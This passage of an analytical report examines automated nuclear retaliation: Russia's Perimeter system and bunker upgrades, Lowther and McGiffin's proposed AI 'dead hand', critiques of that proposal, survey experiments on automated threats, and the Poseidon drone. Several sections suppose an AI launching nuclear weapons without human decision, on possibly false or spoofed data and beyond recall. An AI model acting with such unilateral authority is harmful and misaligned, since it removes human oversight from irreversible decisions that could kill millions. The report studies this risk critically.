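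Podvig's statements about what the Soviet Union built are hard to reconcile. In 2006 he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. In 2026 he wrote that the ability to work automatically had existed in the 1980s, though the Soviet Union was not using it at the time of the 1985 document. Perhaps the first statement was about the command missiles and the second about the command posts that launch them.

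In September 2026, three news organisations published an investigation of Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) uses procurement records to show that, between 2018 and 2024, the Russian military bought more than 600 kilometres of cable and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers for the site. A Russian colonel wrote in 2025 that the bunker had gone on combat duty in 2023. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who took part in the upgrade, wrote in 2026 that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

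Podvig accepts that Russia upgraded the bunker but says it did not "reactivate" Perimeter, because nobody had ever switched the system off. The evidence supports him. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty, and Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig's website, recorded the arrival of new command missiles at a base in August 2022.

The purchases are weak evidence of whether an officer or a computer would make the decision, since a bunker needs steel and cable either way. Khalin's statement is more direct, but Russia could have the capability without using it, and Khalin, as a retired general, has reason to make retaliation sound certain. Ryabikhin also mentions unconfirmed reports that AI software runs the central part of Perimeter, though the steps Yarynich described would need only a few hand-written rules.

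Outside experts see the upgrade as a response to American weapons. Marina Esina (2026), in the Russian government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, quotes the American researcher Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks growing American capabilities worry Russia. She also quotes a Norwegian specialist who points to America's use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. If they are right, better protection for the officers in the bunker could reduce the pressure to replace them with automation.

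Podvig is more concerned about automation earlier in the process, when the system assesses a missile warning and the leadership decides whether to issue the preliminary command. Ryabikhin reports that designers of the Soviet warning satellites planned a visual channel so that operators could help evaluate a launch, but later removed it. They argued that experts had written and tested the algorithm, whereas operators had less training and could be swayed by emotion. Their argument does not account for the chance that the experts had overlooked something, as they had with the sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm.

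### The case for an American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) call for a system more automatic than Perimeter. They argue that hypersonic weapons and hard-to-detect cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, and cite an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. They fear that an enemy may be more willing to attack if it believes it can destroy the American command system before anyone responds.

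Lowther and McGiffin consider three other solutions and see serious drawbacks in all of them. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming. Or it could place missiles close to its opponents, so that those opponents face the same short deadlines and have a reason to negotiate.

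Their fourth option is an AI system that would detect an attack and order a response, choosing from those the president had approved in advance for different kinds of attack. Perimeter waits for a nuclear explosion and then hands the launch decision to a person, but this system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons. It would therefore have unilateral AI authority, and a false alarm could be enough to start a war. Lowther and McGiffin admit that AI often fails and that a system can't learn nuclear war by repeated practice, the way a program can learn the board game Go. They say they mainly want the country to address the shrinking deadline, whichever solution it chooses. They have since repeated their call for a dead hand.

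O'Brien (2019) replies in *Whither Skynet?* that the new weapons have changed the problem less than claimed. An intercontinental hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time, although its target is harder to predict. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could threaten Washington, but they could also do so during the Cold War. The argument about gliders is a good one, but the age of the cruise missile threat doesn't make it any smaller.

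O'Brien's stronger objection is that an AI would have to decide with the worst possible information. An enemy would have strong reasons to feed false data to American sensors before a war, then attack satellites and communications networks once it began. A Go program is given the exact position of every piece, but this system would have to work out whether a silent sensor meant an attack, a fault or a deliberate trick, which people would also struggle to do.

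Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a second strike would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first one. Automatic retaliation wouldn't shoot down the incoming weapons either, so it would save lives only if it deterred the attack. Forces that could survive a first strike would also deter it, without the risk of an automatic launch on a false alarm.

### Officers instead of machines

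There are simpler ways to make sure somebody can retaliate. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts and restoring the ability to refuel the president's aircraft in flight, which would let the president stay in the air longer. Submarines could also carry a version of Britain's "letter of last resort", which gives a submarine's captain the prime minister's instructions in case an attack destroys the government.

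Leaders can also give commanders advance permission to launch, as American presidents did during the Cold War. The arrangements differ mainly in who makes a decision after the attack:

| Arrangement | What triggers a launch | Who decides on the day | Unilateral AI authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance permission | Conditions that the leader set, such as losing contact with the capital | A commander | No |
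| Letter of last resort | The captain concludes that the government is gone | The captain, following the letter | No |
| Perimeter with officers | Nuclear explosions and a lost link, after activation | Officers in a bunker | No |
| Perimeter in automatic mode | The same | Nobody | Yes |
| Lowther and McGiffin's proposal | The AI concludes that an attack is under way | Nobody | Yes |

Delegating to officers is also risky, because one of them might launch without good reason. A leader might also fear that officers would refuse to launch, and Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that this distrust was Russia's reason to automate. Horowitz and colleagues add that a government afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them.

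The governments most afraid of losing their ability to retaliate would probably accept the most risk from automation. A dictator with a small arsenal and unreliable generals would have two motives to automate, since an attack could destroy his weapons before he used them and his generals might refuse to launch them. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces calls for an "automatic and immediate" strike if an attack endangers its command system. The word "automatic" may only mean that officers should not wait for another order, and there is no public evidence that a machine would launch the missiles.

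For a country that trusts its officers, delegation is clearly better than automation. It solves the same problem, and a commander who receives a confusing report can wait for another one. An adversary can also reduce the fear that motivates automation. According to Lowther and McGiffin, once the United States learned about Perimeter, it used its nuclear policy to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership.

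### Making a threat believable

Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that a government could also use automation to get its way in a dispute it started. Suppose Russia invades a small neighbour and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. NATO might not believe the threat, because carrying it out could lead to Russia's own destruction.

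The economist Thomas Schelling compared this kind of contest to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Putting a computer in charge of a nuclear launch could work the same way, since it would carry out the launch even after it became clear how terrible the consequences would be.

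A simple model shows why a small change in risk might matter. The target of the threat yields if:

p × C > S

Here p is the chance of nuclear use that the target expects if it refuses, C is the loss it would suffer from nuclear use, and S is the value of what it would give up by yielding. If C is 1,000 and S is 10 (both invented numbers), the target yields when p is above 1%. If it expects a 0.5% chance that a human leader would carry out the threat, its expected loss from refusing is 5, so it refuses. If automation raises that chance to 3%, the expected loss is 30, so it yields.

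The machine could also launch by mistake, which endangers the country making the threat. Suppose that country would also lose 1,000 in a nuclear war and would gain 10 if its opponent yielded. If the machine has a 0.5% chance of a mistaken launch each month, the expected loss after two months is almost 10, about as much as the country would gain. After three months, it is about 15.

Accident risk can also weaken the threat. Suppose 2.5 percentage points of the target's 3% risk come from accidents that could happen whether or not it yields. Yielding would then reduce the risk by only half a point, which is worth 5, and the target should refuse. The accident risk gives it a reason to yield only if it expects the other side to switch the machine off afterwards.

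### Testing the idea on British politicians

In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. They surveyed 800 members of the British public in 2023, then about 1,060 more and 117 members of parliament (MPs) in 2024. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin first gives NATO a vague warning not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there.

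Participants then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatened to immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. Some participants read that Putin remained in control, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. The MPs read both the Putin and AI versions, in random order.

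In the first public study, the explicit threats had a large effect even before the researchers separated the two versions. The share of people who thought nuclear use was more likely than not rose from 35% to 56%, and support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%. The table shows what automation added to an explicit threat:

| Measure | First public study | Second public study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
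| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to yield | Higher: 20% strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 11% | Slightly higher, not significant | Higher: support for defying Putin was about 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

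The second public study was a harder test because the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to yield was no longer statistically significant. The effect on yielding may therefore depend on how strongly the government insists that nobody can stop the machine.

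The simple model can't explain the result for MPs. They put the chance of nuclear use, p, at about 39% whether Putin or a computer was in charge, yet they were less willing to defy the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The nine-point difference in willingness also amounts to only about ten or eleven MPs.

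Threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the vague warning, explicit threats in the first study made the public see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for much higher defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not make this backlash significantly worse. A government that had already decided to make an explicit threat might therefore see little further political harm in automating it, though the risk of an accident would remain.

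These experiments are reasonable evidence that a leader could be tempted to automate, but participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, which made the threat unusually credible. In a real crisis, NATO might suspect a bluff, because it couldn't easily check the software. Russia would then be risking an accident without the benefit. Secrecy would defeat the purpose, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years.

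The target can also make commitments. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that its leaders could publicly promise not to give in to nuclear threats, but acknowledge that this might escalate a crisis. If both sides make it impossible to back down, neither can avoid war by conceding.

### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon underwater drone raises a different problem because it could operate on its own for a long time after a human decides to use it. It is a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead and enough range to cross an ocean. O'Brien explains that it could evade missile defences and explode near a coastal city or port, but it could not reach STRATCOM in Nebraska and would be unlikely to get close enough to Washington to kill the leadership. It is therefore better suited to retaliation than to a surprise attack on American command, since it could still reach coastal targets if American missile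 defences became much better.

At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, Poseidon would take almost three days to travel 7,000 kilometres. The two sides could agree to a ceasefire during that time, but radio signals travel poorly through seawater, so an order to stop might not arrive. A ballistic missile can't be recalled either, but its flight lasts about half an hour. Horowitz and colleagues warn that uncrewed nuclear weapons could also be hacked or go out of control.

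Poseidon would have unilateral AI authority if Russia sent it on patrol with instructions to attack whenever it lost contact with Moscow. It would not have that authority if a person ordered the attack and chose the target, even if the drone steered itself the whole way. There is no public evidence that Russia plans to give it that authority. But a government that wanted automatic retaliation could find such a weapon attractive, because a drone hidden at sea would be harder to destroy than a bunker.

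### After the first nuclear strike

Leaders may become less reluctant to give up the decision once a nuclear war has begun. McGuire expects them to delegate then, possibly even to AI. The next person in the line of succession might be impossible to reach, and commanders might have to find moving targets faster than their staff could.

Pranay Vaddi, the former arms control official, reads Congress's 2024 reference to "positive human actions" as suggesting that, under American law, a regional commander who receives delegated authority should personally approve each use of a nuclear weapon. But he expects AI's speed in analysing a battle to make this harder to maintain.

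An AI would be less reliable in the conditions that make delegating to it tempting, because nuclear explosions would have destroyed some of the sensors and communications it depended on. An error could still turn a war that has killed a million people into one that kills hundreds of millions.

Automation would also make the war harder to end. Suppose two governments agree to a ceasefire, and 20 automated launch units each have a 95% chance of receiving the order to stop. If the chances are independent, there is only a 36% chance that all 20 receive it. Human commanders could miss the order as well, but they might notice that the other side had stopped firing and wait. An automated unit would do so only if its designers had planned for a ceasefire.
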